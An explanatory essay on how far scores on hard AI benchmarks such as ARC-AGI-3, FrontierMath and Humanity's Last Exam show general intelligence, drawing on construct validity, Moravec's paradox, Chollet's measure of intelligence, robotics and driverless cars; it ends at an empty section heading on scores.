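# What hard benchmark problems reveal about general AI capability

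## What a benchmark score measures and what "general intelligence" means

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. Some benchmarks look like school exams, and others are programming jobs or puzzle games. Developers publish their models' scores as evidence of how capable the models are. As the tests have become harder, an old argument has grown over whether a system that solves very hard problems has something like the general intelligence of a person, or only a collection of skills that happen to be rare among people. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across the whole range of cognitive abilities, but definitions differ, and part of the argument depends on which one is used.

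By late 2026, AI systems had settled mathematical conjectures that had long defeated experts. That autumn, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra nearly completed ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that tests reasoning in unfamiliar situations. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the games, still declined to call the model artificial general intelligence (AGI). Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* calls the result a major milestone but repeats the foundation's statement at the launch that a near-perfect score would not be proof of AGI. A few months earlier, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics, but then did badly at the same games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) acknowledges that the poor result puzzled the company.

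A mathematician who could do one but not the other would be very unusual. Whether the same gap is unusual in a machine depends on what the scores measure.

### How a benchmark is built, run and scored

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and broke each into four parts: the phenomenon its makers want to measure, a task that stands in for it, a metric that scores the task, and a claim based on the score. In GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school word problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give a short answer to each problem, and the metric is exact match, so an answer earns credit only if it matches the key. People can cite the same score for a modest claim (this model handles grade-school problems) or an ambitious one (this model reasons logically).

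Small choices in how a benchmark is built affect the score. Its questions are a sample from a much larger pool, and that sample can be lopsided. Bean and colleagues give the example of a benchmark that reuses questions from AIME, a mathematics contest that forbids calculators. AIME problems use numbers that are convenient for hand arithmetic, so a good score on the benchmark would not predict how well a model handles less convenient numbers.

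The conditions of the test matter at least as much. A model always runs inside a harness, the software that controls what it sees, what it remembers from one step to the next and which tools it may use. GPT-6 Astra's best score on ARC-AGI-3 was 62.7% in a harness that carried forward only the notes the model saved, and 99.9% in one that also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests. The lower score comes from a minimal set-up that is the same for every company's models, and the higher one from a set-up that lets the model use the memory features its maker designed for it, so neither is the single correct score.

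Contamination, the presence of test questions, answers or close copies in a model's training data, can also inflate scores. When researchers wrote new problems in the style of GSM8K, scores dropped significantly, and Bean and colleagues think contamination is the likely reason. Test makers can reduce the problem by keeping some questions private, but when many developers spend years trying to improve on one benchmark, they still end up with techniques that suit that benchmark, even if nobody cheats.

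To make a score meaningful, test makers often compare it with a human baseline, which is the score or effort of a stated group of people on the same tasks. For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the general public, not selected for puzzle skill. It set each level's baseline at the median number of moves, counting only people who finished the level. In *Nobody is Doing AI Benchmarking Right*, Lenthall-Cleary and Gaboriault complain that almost all benchmarks give a single figure for "human performance", or none. A model that beats the average person by 20% might be just above the middle of the population or far above its most capable members, and readers can't tell which from a single figure. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting AI evaluations, calls for developers to report how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited and what resources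 they could use.

A benchmark can also become saturated, meaning that the best models score so near the maximum that the test no longer separates them. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) describes this happening to MMLU, a multiple-choice test across subjects from astronomy to international law. In 2020 the best language model scored 43.9%, where blind guessing earns 25%. By 2023 GPT-4 had reached 86.4%. Since 2024 the frontier models, meaning the most capable ones available at a given date, have all scored between 88% and 93%. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so there is little room for higher scores. Saturation does not by itself show that the models have mastered law or astronomy.

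All of these are problems of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in *AI now beats humans at basic tasks* (2024), warns that a benchmark named after a general ability is not the same thing as that ability. One of her examples is an image classifier that did well at spotting malignant skin cancers. It relied partly on rulers, which were more common in the photographs of malignant tumours, so its score was accurate but misleading as a measure of diagnostic ability.

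Only 53.4% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed came with any evidence for their construct validity, and 16% used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare models. Fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks. The sample consists of conference papers up to 2024, so it excludes tests that companies built and released on their own, which could be better or worse.

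### Why percentage points share no common unit

A ten-point gain on one test is not necessarily twice the improvement of a five-point gain on another. Even equal gains can differ: going from 50% to 60% removes a fifth of a model's errors, while going from 89% to 99% removes ten elevenths of them. Which improvement is bigger depends on what the skill is for. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on AI measurement, contrasts an autopilot, where the last fraction of a percent may be nearly all that matters, with scientific breakthroughs, where any success rate above zero could be transformative.

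The essay's main point is that benchmark scores, taken as measures of ability, are closer to an ordinal scale than an interval scale. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, every step is the same size, while an ordinal scale gives only an order. If one pupil gets six out of ten on a mathematics test and another gets four, the first is probably better at mathematics, but we can't conclude that they are 50% better.

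Scores on different tests are even harder to compare, because the makers of each test decide where its zero and maximum fall. When Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions, appeared in early 2025, good models scored around 90% on MMLU, but the best model scored 13.4% on the new test, according to Lee. Riemer and Peter (2026) explain in *AI is failing ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’* that opening scores were low because the test's makers had removed any question that a leading model could already answer. The new test is clearly harder than MMLU, but points on one can't be converted into points on the other.

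### From an examination to competence

The bar examination, which American law graduates take to get a licence, is a test for people that has also been used to test machines. Its most common version has 200 multiple-choice questions, six short essays and two longer written tasks, worth 400 points in total. When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it said the model had scored in the top 10% of test-takers, and the claim spread widely.

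In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, Martínez (2024) traces that percentile to its most likely source, a chart from a February sitting of the exam in Illinois. Most people who take the exam in February have already failed it in July. The same 298 points put GPT-4 at about the 68th percentile among July candidates, about the 62nd among people taking the exam for the first time, and about the 48th among those who passed. On the essays alone, GPT-4 was at roughly the 15th percentile among those who passed.

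Even if the machine really had beaten nine lawyers in ten, we would still need to ask what that score shows about its other abilities. In a person, a high score on a demanding exam is a sign of much more than the exam covers. Candidates have spent years reading and arguing about cases, and they have abilities that nobody thinks to test, such as following a client's story over several months or noticing that they don't know something and looking it up. People who do well on one mental test also tend to do well on others. An examiner can therefore test a few abilities and infer a good deal about the rest.

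Even for people, a bar exam score is weaker evidence of legal skill than it sounds. *Relationship of Bar Examinations to Performance Tests of Lawyering Skills* (Klein, 1983) compared 485 applicants' results on a bar exam and a two-day test of practical legal work, and found that the two measured similar but not identical skills. Martínez adds that the exam covers general law rather than the law of any particular state, and that multiple-choice questions are not part of lawyers' daily work.

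For a machine, the link between exam performance and practice needs separate evidence. A language model learned from an enormous amount of text, much of which it can reproduce or approximate, so in Martínez's phrase it takes a closed-book exam "open-book". It also lacks the years of ordinary life and legal training that connect a human candidate's exam performance to their other abilities. Still, a model that answers questions it has never seen has some ability that extends beyond those questions, so Riemer and Peter go too far when they conclude that for AI the test measures only performance on the test. Researchers can find out how far that ability extends by testing the model on other work.

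The law offers a hint of where the gap between test scores and performance in practice might lie. In March 2026 the legal software company Descrybe compared its own product with general-purpose models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 200 practice questions for the bar exam. According to Descrybe's *AI Built for Law Outperforms ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini* (2026), the general models each missed between 13 and 23, so even the weakest got more than 88% right. LawNext's *AI Legal Research Startup Descrybe Launches Legal Reasoning Tool* (2026) reports the company's caveat that the questions may have been in the models' training data. Courts around the world have issued more than 2,000 decisions involving material fabricated by AI, according to a public database cited by Hicks (2026) in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*. The best-known fault is a citation to a case that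 does not exist.

That count can't be read as an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings used AI without mishap. The models involved also go back to 2023, and most of the decisions concern people who were representing themselves. But the count does show a kind of failure that multiple-choice questions cannot detect, since they never require anyone to cite a case. A human candidate who knew that much law would be very unlikely to invent a precedent, so examiners had little reason to check for it.

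### Competing ideas of AGI

Whether a benchmark score supports a claim about general intelligence depends on what "general" means. One definition is based on breadth, so an AGI can do whatever people can do. Lenthall-Cleary and Gaboriault point out that this is often taken to mean matching the best human at every task, a standard no human meets. ARC Prize instead defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. OpenAI's charter defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.

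One system could satisfy some of these definitions and fail others. A model trained on every existing subject might have great breadth but be slow to learn anything new, and a very fast learner might not yet know anything an employer would pay for. The ARC-AGI-3 result is mostly evidence about learning, and only about part of it, because the games are closed-ended and follow fixed rules. EconoTimes (2026) notes that Astra's two scores left open whether it meets OpenAI's economic standard. Humanity's Last Exam likewise cautions that high accuracy on its test "would not alone suggest autonomous research capabilities or artificial general intelligence" (quoted in Riemer and Peter).

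### Three things "hard" can mean

The word "hard" causes as much confusion as "general". It can mean that few people can do a task, that the task takes a skilled person a long time, or that it takes a lot of computation. We use one word for all three because they often go together in everyday life, but a task can be hard in one sense without being hard in the others.

| Task | Who can do it | Time for a person | Computation for a machine |
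|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply two eight-digit numbers in the head | Very few people | Under a minute for a champion | One processor instruction |
| The same sum with pencil and paper | Most adults who remember the school method | Several minutes | One processor instruction |
| Recognise a cat in a photograph | Almost everyone, including toddlers | Under a second | Billions of operations |
| Sort a million photographs into cats and dogs | Almost everyone | About seven 40-hour weeks, at one a second | A million times as much again |

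Few people can multiply large numbers in their heads because it is hard to keep dozens of intermediate digits in mind. Most people can do the same arithmetic on paper, though it takes longer. Recognising a cat feels effortless, but a standard image-recognition program of the mid-2010s needed about four billion multiplications, each with an addition, to label one small photograph. Researchers count such work in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step of arithmetic such as one multiplication. By that count, a toddler recognising a cat is doing a task billions of times larger than a mental-arithmetic champion's multiplication.

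A task's length is also different from its difficulty. The evaluation group METR grades tasks by how long they take skilled people, which it measured by hiring programmers and timing them. Lee reports that speeding up a program that tests trading strategies took them about eight hours. This method puts very different tasks on one scale, which percentage scores cannot do, but the scale measures human time. Sorting the million photographs would rank far above the eight-digit sum, although anyone can sort the photographs and hardly anyone can do the sum in their head.

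## Why a problem few people can solve may be easy for a machine

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make computers play draughts or take an intelligence test at an adult's level, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move about. AI researchers call this Moravec's paradox. People now commonly use the term for a broader claim than Moravec made, that whatever is hard for people is easy for machines and vice versa. Even if only his original observation holds, a machine might solve benchmark problems that few people can solve and still lack abilities that almost everyone has.

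### Moravec's evolutionary explanation

By 1965 computers could prove theorems in geometry and solve calculus problems. In the early 1970s, research groups at MIT and Stanford connected their computers to television cameras and robot arms, and the results were a shock. Moravec (1991), in *The Universal Robot*, recalls that the pure reasoning programs worked about as well as first-year college students, while the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table. Twenty years later, two computers at Carnegie Mellon University played chess at grandmaster level if somebody typed in the moves, but a machine that could find and move ordinary chess pieces would still have been complex and unreliable.

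Moravec argues that seeing and moving have kept animals alive for hundreds of millions of years, so natural selection has organised large parts of the brain to do them efficiently. The kind of reasoning used in chess may be less than 100,000 years old, and people aren't very good at it. We fail to notice this because everybody can see and move, which makes those skills seem ordinary, and because until recently we had no competition at reasoning. One of Moravec's examples is William Shanks, who spent several years calculating pi by hand to 707 digits and got every digit after the 527th wrong, whereas in 1989 a computer calculated more than a billion digits.

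On this account, the difficulty people have with a task may depend as much on the human brain as on the task. A computer can easily do sums that strain a champion of mental arithmetic. People find those sums hard because our ancestors never needed to do them.

### Why a wide gap between people might mark an easy task

A skill's age can't be the whole explanation. In *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, an essay for the research group Epoch AI, Erdil (2024) points out that basic communication is an old skill too, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. Erdil adds more steps to the argument and arrives at a rule for guessing which tasks machines will master early.

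The human genome holds about 400 megabytes of information, by Erdil's estimate, while the strengths of the brain's connections would fill something like 100 terabytes, about 250,000 times as much. So genes can specify a general design, a way of learning and some basic instincts, but the rest of what an adult brain knows has to come from experience. Evolution's role has therefore been closer to that of the engineers who decide how to build and train a neural network than to the training itself.

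Erdil then asks why people still beat machines at some things. Epoch AI attributes differences in performance to computing power, data and algorithms. Erdil judged that the leading AI systems of 2024 already matched or exceeded the brain on computing power and data, so wherever people did better, the brain must have had better algorithms. We should expect to find those algorithms where evolution had a long time to work and selection was strong. Vision and movement meet both conditions. Communication meets only the first, because speaking well is of little use to an animal whose companions can't understand it. General reasoning evolved too recently to meet the first condition.

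Erdil argues that people differ little in traits that have been under intense selection for a long time. Nobody has a metabolism ten times as efficient as their neighbour's, but one mathematician could easily be ten times as productive as another for genetic reasons. We tend to judge how hard a task is by how far the best performers are ahead of the typical person, or of ourselves, so skills that evolution has refined in everyone look easy and those it has barely improved look hard.

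The wider the gap in skill between the median person and the best after the same amount of training, the earlier machines should be able to do a task. For example, Erdil thinks muscle control is harder than language and language is harder than chess, the reverse of how most people would rank them.

| Skill | Rough age | Gap between ordinary people and the best | When machines caught up |
|---|---|---|---|
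| Chess | About 1,500 years | Huge: a grandmaster beats a casual player essentially every time | 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion |
| Language | Probably 100,000 years or more | Moderate: nearly everyone talks fluently, but few write well | Early 2020s, with fluent chatbots |
| Everyday muscle control | Hundreds of millions of years | Small: nearly everyone can pick up an egg without breaking it | Not yet, in an ordinary home |

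The order fits, but Erdil already knew most of it when he wrote, so the example illustrates the rule but can't test it. The condition about equal training is also hard to meet. Playing the violin is muscle control, yet the gap between a concert violinist and the median person is enormous. Much of that gap comes from practice, but no one has given a random sample of adults 10,000 hours of lessons to find out how much. There is also no common scale for comparing how much people vary in chess ability with how much they vary in the ability to walk. Erdil calls this kind of gap one signal among many and concedes that it doesn't always work well.

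*A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (Schaal, 2025) tries to quantify the idea. Schaal had three AI models rate about 19,000 job tasks from a US government database on four features: how much people's performance varies, how much training data exists, how much of the know-how is hard to put into words, and how far ahead the brain's algorithms are. Management, science and engineering came out as the most exposed to automation, and maintenance, farming and construction as the least, much as Erdil had predicted. But nobody checked the ratings against what machines could actually do. Schaal admits that examples in the instructions may have influenced the results, and one of the models rated almost any job with "technician" in its title as highly exposed. The index therefore shows what the theory implies for the labour market, but the theory itself still needs evidence.

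### The tasks that nobody talks about

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan thinks Moravec's paradox is neither true nor useful. In AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026), he argues that nobody had ever tested it. A proper test would measure how hard each task in a sample is for people and for AI, then plot the results. Choosing the sample is the first problem, because AI researchers discuss the tasks they find interesting. If tasks are grouped by whether they are easy or hard for people and easy or hard for AI, those interesting tasks come from only two of the four groups.

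| | Easy for AI | Hard for AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy for people** | Judging how bright an image is; playing noughts and crosses | Playing football |
| **Hard for people** | Searching the web | Picking hit songs; predicting share prices; reading undeciphered scripts |

Programmers routinely solve thousands of tasks like those in the top left corner. Serious researchers mostly avoid the bottom right because they expect no progress there. They work on football because people show that it can be done, and on web search because a machine that does it well is worth a lot of money.

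Suppose there are 100 tasks, of which 40 are easy for both people and machines, 40 are hard for both, 10 are easy only for people, and 10 are easy only for machines. Difficulty for people and difficulty for machines then have a correlation of +0.6, so tasks that are hard for people tend to be hard for machines too. If researchers discussed only the 20 tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other, the correlation among those would be −1, and it would seem that whatever is hard for people is always easy for machines.

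Which tasks are hard for machines also changes over time. Recognising objects in photographs was a standard example of something easy for people and hard for machines until about 2012, when deep learning transformed it. Narayanan notes that most of the ideas behind that breakthrough dated from the 1980s, before Moravec's book came out. The missing element was the use of graphics chips to run them. So a task can be "hard for AI" because current methods can't do it, or just because nobody has yet run a working method with enough computing power.

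Several studies from 2026 directly compare what is hard for people with what is hard for AI models, and they support parts of both positions. Wang, Insulla and Montanari (2026), in *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems*, gave 100 small puzzles of five types to people recruited online and to three AI models. They measured difficulty by how long people took and how much text the models generated while reasoning. Within a single type of puzzle, people and models largely agreed on which puzzles were harder, with average correlations between 0.59 and 0.72. When all 100 puzzles were pooled, the correlation was negative, between −0.51 and −0.32. Arithmetic puzzles that require making 24 from four given numbers were the hardest type for people and the easiest for every model, while mazes were the hardest for the models and easier than average for people.

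That reversal affects how to interpret a hard benchmark. Test makers who replace school mathematics with research mathematics can expect the new problems to be harder for machines too, since both are the same kind of task. But they can't assume that a machine that copes with the harder mathematics will also cope with a different kind of task that people find easier. However, five types of puzzle are far too few to settle whether the overall relationship is positive or negative. Replacing mazes with another kind of puzzle might change the sign, which is Narayanan's complaint about the paradox in general.

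In other comparisons, tasks that are harder for people also tend to be harder for models overall, with striking exceptions. *LEVANTE-bench* (2026) found this tendency across six tasks designed for children, although the models did very well on vocabulary and very badly at mentally rotating shapes. *CogToM* (2026) tests understanding of other people's thoughts and perceptions. On one group of its questions about perception, human experts agreed every time, while models averaged below 30%. In *Artificial Effort* (2026), 23 language models got every addition right but struggled with simple visual tasks such as counting zeros.

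*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests AI agents on everyday computer work and sorts the jobs by how long a person would need. Of the jobs that would take a person more than two hours, 76.3% were also hard for the agents, but only 11.1% of the jobs that would take less than half an hour were easy for them. Time is a rough measure of difficulty, since long jobs aren't necessarily difficult, but the results suggest that the two halves of the slogan should be judged separately. There is good evidence that a task can be easy for people and hard for machines, but much less evidence that a task becomes easy for machines *because* people find it hard.

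### Closed and open domains

Narayanan also doubts the evolutionary story. Reasoning may be new, but it builds on abilities that animals have been evolving for hundreds of millions of years, and abstract reasoning may not be a separate skill that a machine could learn without them. The reasoning programs that impressed Moravec handled problems such as how to stack blocks. They worked in what Narayanan calls closed domains, where a complete set of rules determines what can happen, and they quickly failed when applied to the real world. IBM's Watson had the same trouble after succeeding in narrow demonstrations.

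Chess is a closed domain, unlike law and medicine, which are open. AI as Normal Technology offers two possible reasons why this difference matters so much. First, a chess program can get immediate feedback from millions of games, but nobody can mark millions of legal arguments quickly and accurately, so a machine has no comparable way to practise them. Second, however well a machine reasons about a disease, it is limited by existing medical knowledge unless it does new research, which takes time. Neither reason has to do with the age of a skill, and both limits apply to people too.

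This offers a different explanation for why a rare human skill may come easily to a machine. Many of the intellectual feats we most admire, like chess or competition mathematics, have fixed rules and results that are easy to check. A developer can have a machine practise such verifiable tasks far more than any person could. Erdil's variance rule and Narayanan's distinction therefore often lead to the same prediction. They lead to different predictions for skills such as running a large company, where the best people are far ahead of the typical manager but nobody can score a decision quickly. Erdil expected AI to take over substantial parts of that work early, though he thought a shortage of data would be a particularly severe obstacle.

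### Skill that developers can buy

François Chollet, then at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill at chess, like a score on the bar exam, should be treated with caution as evidence of general ability. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have used some general ability to learn it, but a machine may have acquired its skill another way. In the 1970s, many researchers thought that chess required the full range of human thought, and that a champion program would therefore have to reproduce it. Building Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, taught its makers how to build a chess program but very little about human thinking.

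Chollet describes two ways developers can give a program skill. They can write their own knowledge into it, as Deep Blue's engineers did, or they can add training data. To show how far data alone can go, Chollet describes a lookup table that stores situations with the right response to each. When a new situation comes up, the program finds the nearest stored one and copies its response. With unlimited examples, it could master any video game, though hardly anyone would call it intelligent.

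OpenAI Five, a program for the team game Dota 2, beat top human players after training on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who weren't champions found reliable ways to beat it within days. The version of the game it played had only 16 of the more than 100 characters.

So Chollet proposes to define intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill. The definition has four ingredients:

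- **Scope** is the range of tasks under consideration. Chollet doesn't believe in intelligence over every possible task, and thinks that tests of human-like intelligence should stick to tasks that matter to people.
- **Generalization difficulty** is how far the real task differs from the practice.
- **Priors** are the useful information about the task that the system has before it starts to learn.
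- **Experience** is the new and useful information that it receives while learning.

Leaving out some technical detail, they combine like this:

> Intelligence = the average, over all tasks in the scope, of: value of the task × skill reached × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

The full version also weights each possible course of training by how likely it is, so a system that learns a task only some of the time gets a lower score.

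Chollet measures priors, experience and generalization difficulty using an idea from mathematics, the length of the shortest computer program that performs a task well enough. Priors are the fraction of that program that the system's starting state already supplies. Experience is the useful information gained at each step of practice, added up and divided by the program's length. Generalization difficulty is the fraction of the task's shortest program that is still missing, given both the system's starting state and the shortest program that gets the practice examples exactly right.

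One of Chollet's examples shows why practice may not be enough. Suppose the practice data are two points on a line, −0.75 labeled "false" and 0.15 labeled "true". A very short rule that fits both is "true if the number is above zero". This rule fails on the test point, −0.1, which is labeled "true". A longer program that stores both practice points and copies the label of the nearest one would have got it right.

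Suppose two systems become equally skilled at a task whose shortest good program is 1,000 bits long. System A starts with 100 bits of the program and gains 300 from practice. The remaining 600 are the generalization difficulty, so its ratio under the formula is 0.6 ÷ (0.1 + 0.3), or 1.5. System B starts with 600 bits and gains 300, which leaves 100, so its ratio is 0.1 ÷ (0.6 + 0.3), or about 0.11. The two would get the same benchmark score, but by Chollet's measure A is more than thirteen times as intelligent on this task.

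Nobody can apply the formula exactly, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program that does a job. Chollet offers it as a guide to designing better tests, such as the ARC puzzles. He acknowledges that the choice of tasks and their values is subjective, and that other definitions may be just as valid. A practical objection is that a patient who needs a diagnosis won't care how efficiently the system learned medicine. But efficiency matters when we want to predict how a system will do at something it hasn't practised. People make this prediction when they take success on a hard benchmark as a sign of general intelligence.

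In Chollet's formula, we can count the enormous amount of text a language model trained on as experience, or we can treat the trained model as the starting point and count what it knows as priors. Either way, whatever is relevant to the task goes in the denominator. A high score on a problem that resembles the training text is therefore weak evidence of intelligence in Chollet's sense, even if very few people could have solved it.

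### Mathematics and software in 2026

Erdil's list of work that AI would take over early began with abstract reasoning in mathematics and science, followed by software engineering. The prediction has held up very well in mathematics. Within two years, AI systems had settled long-standing open problems, and Wang and colleagues judge the latest systems comparable to highly skilled human researchers. The prediction has also held up in software, where AI agents now handle programming jobs that would take a skilled person many hours.

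Narayanan's essay treats superhuman AI reasoning as a myth, which already looks wrong in mathematics. But his idea that progress depends on feedback predicts success in mathematics and software, the two fields where checking is easiest, since a computer can verify a formal proof or run a program against a set of tests. It also fits the law, where models do well on multiple-choice questions but courts keep receiving citations to cases that don't exist.

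Mathematical research blurs Narayanan's line between closed and open domains. The rules of proof are fixed, but they don't determine which idea a mathematician should try, and choosing one used to look like the open-ended part of the job. We can't tell from success in mathematics alone whether an easily checked answer is enough to let machines learn that part too, or whether the ability is more general than Narayanan allows.

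### Driverless cars

On Erdil's view, driving should be hard for machines because it depends on vision and quick reactions, and almost every adult can learn it in a few dozen hours. Self-driving cars did take a long time to develop. AI as Normal Technology reports that Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent, began testing on public roads more than 15 years ago, and that self-driving cars are already much safer than human drivers. Waymo now carries paying passengers without a driver in several US cities.

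Driving relies heavily on perception, but machines can do it, so people who dismissed driverless cars because of Moravec's paradox were wrong. It helps that driving takes little dexterity, since the controls only steer the car, speed it up and slow it down.

Chollet had different doubts. In 2019 he thought the deep learning of the time would need impractical amounts of data to produce a car that could drive anywhere, and he cited a finding that 30 million training situations were not enough for a simple version of the method. Waymo's cars still don't drive everywhere. In November 2026 California barred them from freeways after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to drive around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says nobody was hurt. A human driver may never have seen that scene either, but would usually understand what the police wanted. The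 cars are very good at the driving they have been prepared for and do worst in unusual situations, much as we would expect from Chollet's account.

### Household robots

Moravec was much too optimistic about his own field, robotics. In 1991 he expected a first generation of general-purpose robots between 2000 and 2010 that would, among other things, clean bathrooms and cook gourmet meals from fresh ingredients. He thought reasoning programs would be "quite superhuman" in about 40 years, which looks about right for mathematics. His explanation of why robotics is hard has held up better than his timetable.

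By late 2026 people could hire a humanoid robot to clean their home, but it was mainly controlled by a person working remotely. CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* (2026) describes a pilot service in San Francisco, open to 1,000 households, in which Tau Robotics' humanoids vacuum, wipe kitchen counters and take out the rubbish for $30 an hour. Each robot costs $50,000 to make. According to Humanoid.guide's *Tau Robotics offers humanoid cleaning service in San Francisco*, the company's chief says that current AI can't fully control a humanoid robot by itself, so a human operator does it with some help from AI. The roboticist Ken Goldberg says some chores are harder still, such as picking things up off the floor and wiping around and underneath objects.

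*Humanoid home robots are on the market* (Sandoval, 2026) describes a similar arrangement for Neo, a $20,000 home robot from 1X. When a task gets tricky, an employee in a virtual-reality headset takes over. Companies shipped more than 38,000 humanoid robots in the first nine months of 2026, by Counterpoint Research's count, but the industry site HumanoidMegaHub reports that theme parks, shops and public venues accounted for most of the recent growth.

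*X2Real* (2026) tested four general-purpose robot control systems on simulated tabletop tasks. One succeeded 53.9% of the time in conditions like those of its training and 34.3% of the time in unfamiliar ones. Another finished fewer than 5% of its tasks even in familiar conditions, although it got about a third of the way through them on average. The systems often planned and began a sensible series of actions, but then failed at a final step that required precision. Moravec and Erdil would expect this, since fine control of the hands is the part of these tasks that evolution has had longest to perfect.

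Planning household jobs is also hard for machines, apart from the physical work. In *When Robots Do the Chores*, Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested models on planning long household jobs. The best models reached 59% of the individual goals but completed only 16% of the jobs in full. The models included OpenAI's GPT-5, which is now well behind the frontier, so current ones may do better. Planning is supposed to be the easy, recently evolved part of such jobs. The models' failure at it fits Narayanan's account more closely, because a home is an open domain in which no list of rules covers everything that can happen.

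A shortage of data could also explain much of the lag. Language models learned from a vast store of text that people had already written, but no comparable record exists of what people do with their hands, so researchers have to make one. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) describes the 2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge, a competition in simulated housework whose organisers supplied 200 demonstrations of each of 100 activities, such as turning on a radio. The demonstrations total about 1,950 hours, less than a year of full-time work for one person. If data is the main obstacle, household robots could improve quickly once companies have recorded enough of it, and the remote operators now cleaning kitchens may be helping to supply it. Narayanan warns against taking comfort from the slow progress so far, since computer vision also looked intractable until shortly before it worked.

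## Examinations set by experts: FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam

FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam are meant to contain questions that only a few specialists can answer. FrontierMath is a set of several hundred mathematics problems from Epoch AI, the research group that published Erdil's essay. Humanity's Last Exam covers dozens of academic subjects. At first, models failed nearly all the questions in both tests. By late 2026, the best models could solve almost every FrontierMath problem and about two thirds of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam.

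### How the specialists set their questions

More than 70 mathematicians helped to write FrontierMath, according to *Thinking Machines* (2025), and Epoch released the first problems in late 2024. The problems are grouped by the training a person would need, from roughly undergraduate (Tier 1) to graduate (Tier 2) and research level (Tier 3). In 2025 Epoch added Tier 4, 50 problems meant as short research projects. Its description, quoted in *AI co-mathematician* (2026), suggested that some might remain "unsolved by AI for decades".

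Yang-Hui He (2026), who helped write Tier 4, recalls in *Calabi-Yau at 50* that Epoch flew 30 people to Berkeley in May 2025 to invent problems worthy of a professional mathematician or a very gifted graduate student. InsideHook's *30 Mathematicians Took on AI in a Battle for the Ages* adds that they worked in teams of six, were offered $7,500 for each question that OpenAI's o4-mini could not solve, and found ten such questions.

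Checking a proof takes an expert a long time, so each FrontierMath problem must have one exact answer, usually a very large whole number. The model can reason at length and run code before submitting a short program that returns its answer. A correct answer earns one point, with no partial credit. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* estimates that a typical problem would take a researcher in the relevant branch of mathematics several hours, and the hardest several days. Epoch has published twelve problems and keeps the rest private.

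*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced the broader test. Nearly 1,000 people at more than 500 institutions wrote its questions. Most of these contributors were professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees. Scale AI, a data company that helped make the exam, lists prizes of $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. About a quarter of the questions are multiple choice, and the rest need a short answer. One in seven includes a diagram or picture. Every question was supposed to have a clear answer that is easy to verify but hard to find with a quick internet search. The makers published 2,500 questions and kept others private to check for contamination.

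The makers kept only questions that the leading models got wrong, so a question could qualify because it was deep, because it was obscure, or because its answer key was wrong.

### A FrontierMath problem in plain words

One of the public examples in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath problems*, labeled medium-low in difficulty, is to count the different sets of four matrices that satisfy certain rules. A matrix is a grid of numbers that describes a way of moving points around in space, and these have 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. Applying any one of the four matrices twice must leave every point where it started. Some pairs must have the same effect in either order, and the other pairs must obey a more complicated rule. Two sets count as the same if they differ only in the choice of coordinates.

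Trying out matrices is hopeless, since each one contains a million numbers. But the problem's rules also describe the four possible swaps of neighbouring cards in a row of five. Making the same swap twice changes nothing, two swaps that don't overlap can happen in either order, and two that do overlap obey the complicated rule in the problem. The matrices therefore represent shuffles of five cards, and mathematicians have long known how to build every such representation from seven kinds of block: two of size 1, two of size 4, two of size 5 and one of size 6.

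The problem is then to count the ways to choose blocks whose sizes add up to 1,000, much like counting the ways to make ten dollars in change from seven kinds of coin. If the matrices had only four rows, the answer would be 7, because there are five ways to combine the two kinds of size-1 block and two ways to use a single block of size 4. For 1,000 rows, the answer, calculated by computer, is 625,243,878,951.

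Most of the difficulty lies in recognising the shuffle, and the work after that is routine. Someone who has studied representation theory, the relevant branch of algebra, might spot it in minutes, while someone who hasn't might never see it. Harder problems need rarer knowledge and many more steps. One public Tier 4 problem, by the number theorist Ken Ono, has an answer of about 70 digits. Yang-Hui He writes that most mathematicians outside the field couldn't even make sense of the question.

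The large answers are hard to guess, and in some problems a plausible guess is also wrong. An easier example asks how many solutions an equation has in a number system with 5^18 elements. In the systems with 5, 25 and 125 elements, the equation has 6, 26 and 126 solutions, one more than the number of elements. Extending that pattern to 5^18 elements gives an answer that is off by nearly 12 million.

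### Scores from late 2024 to late 2026

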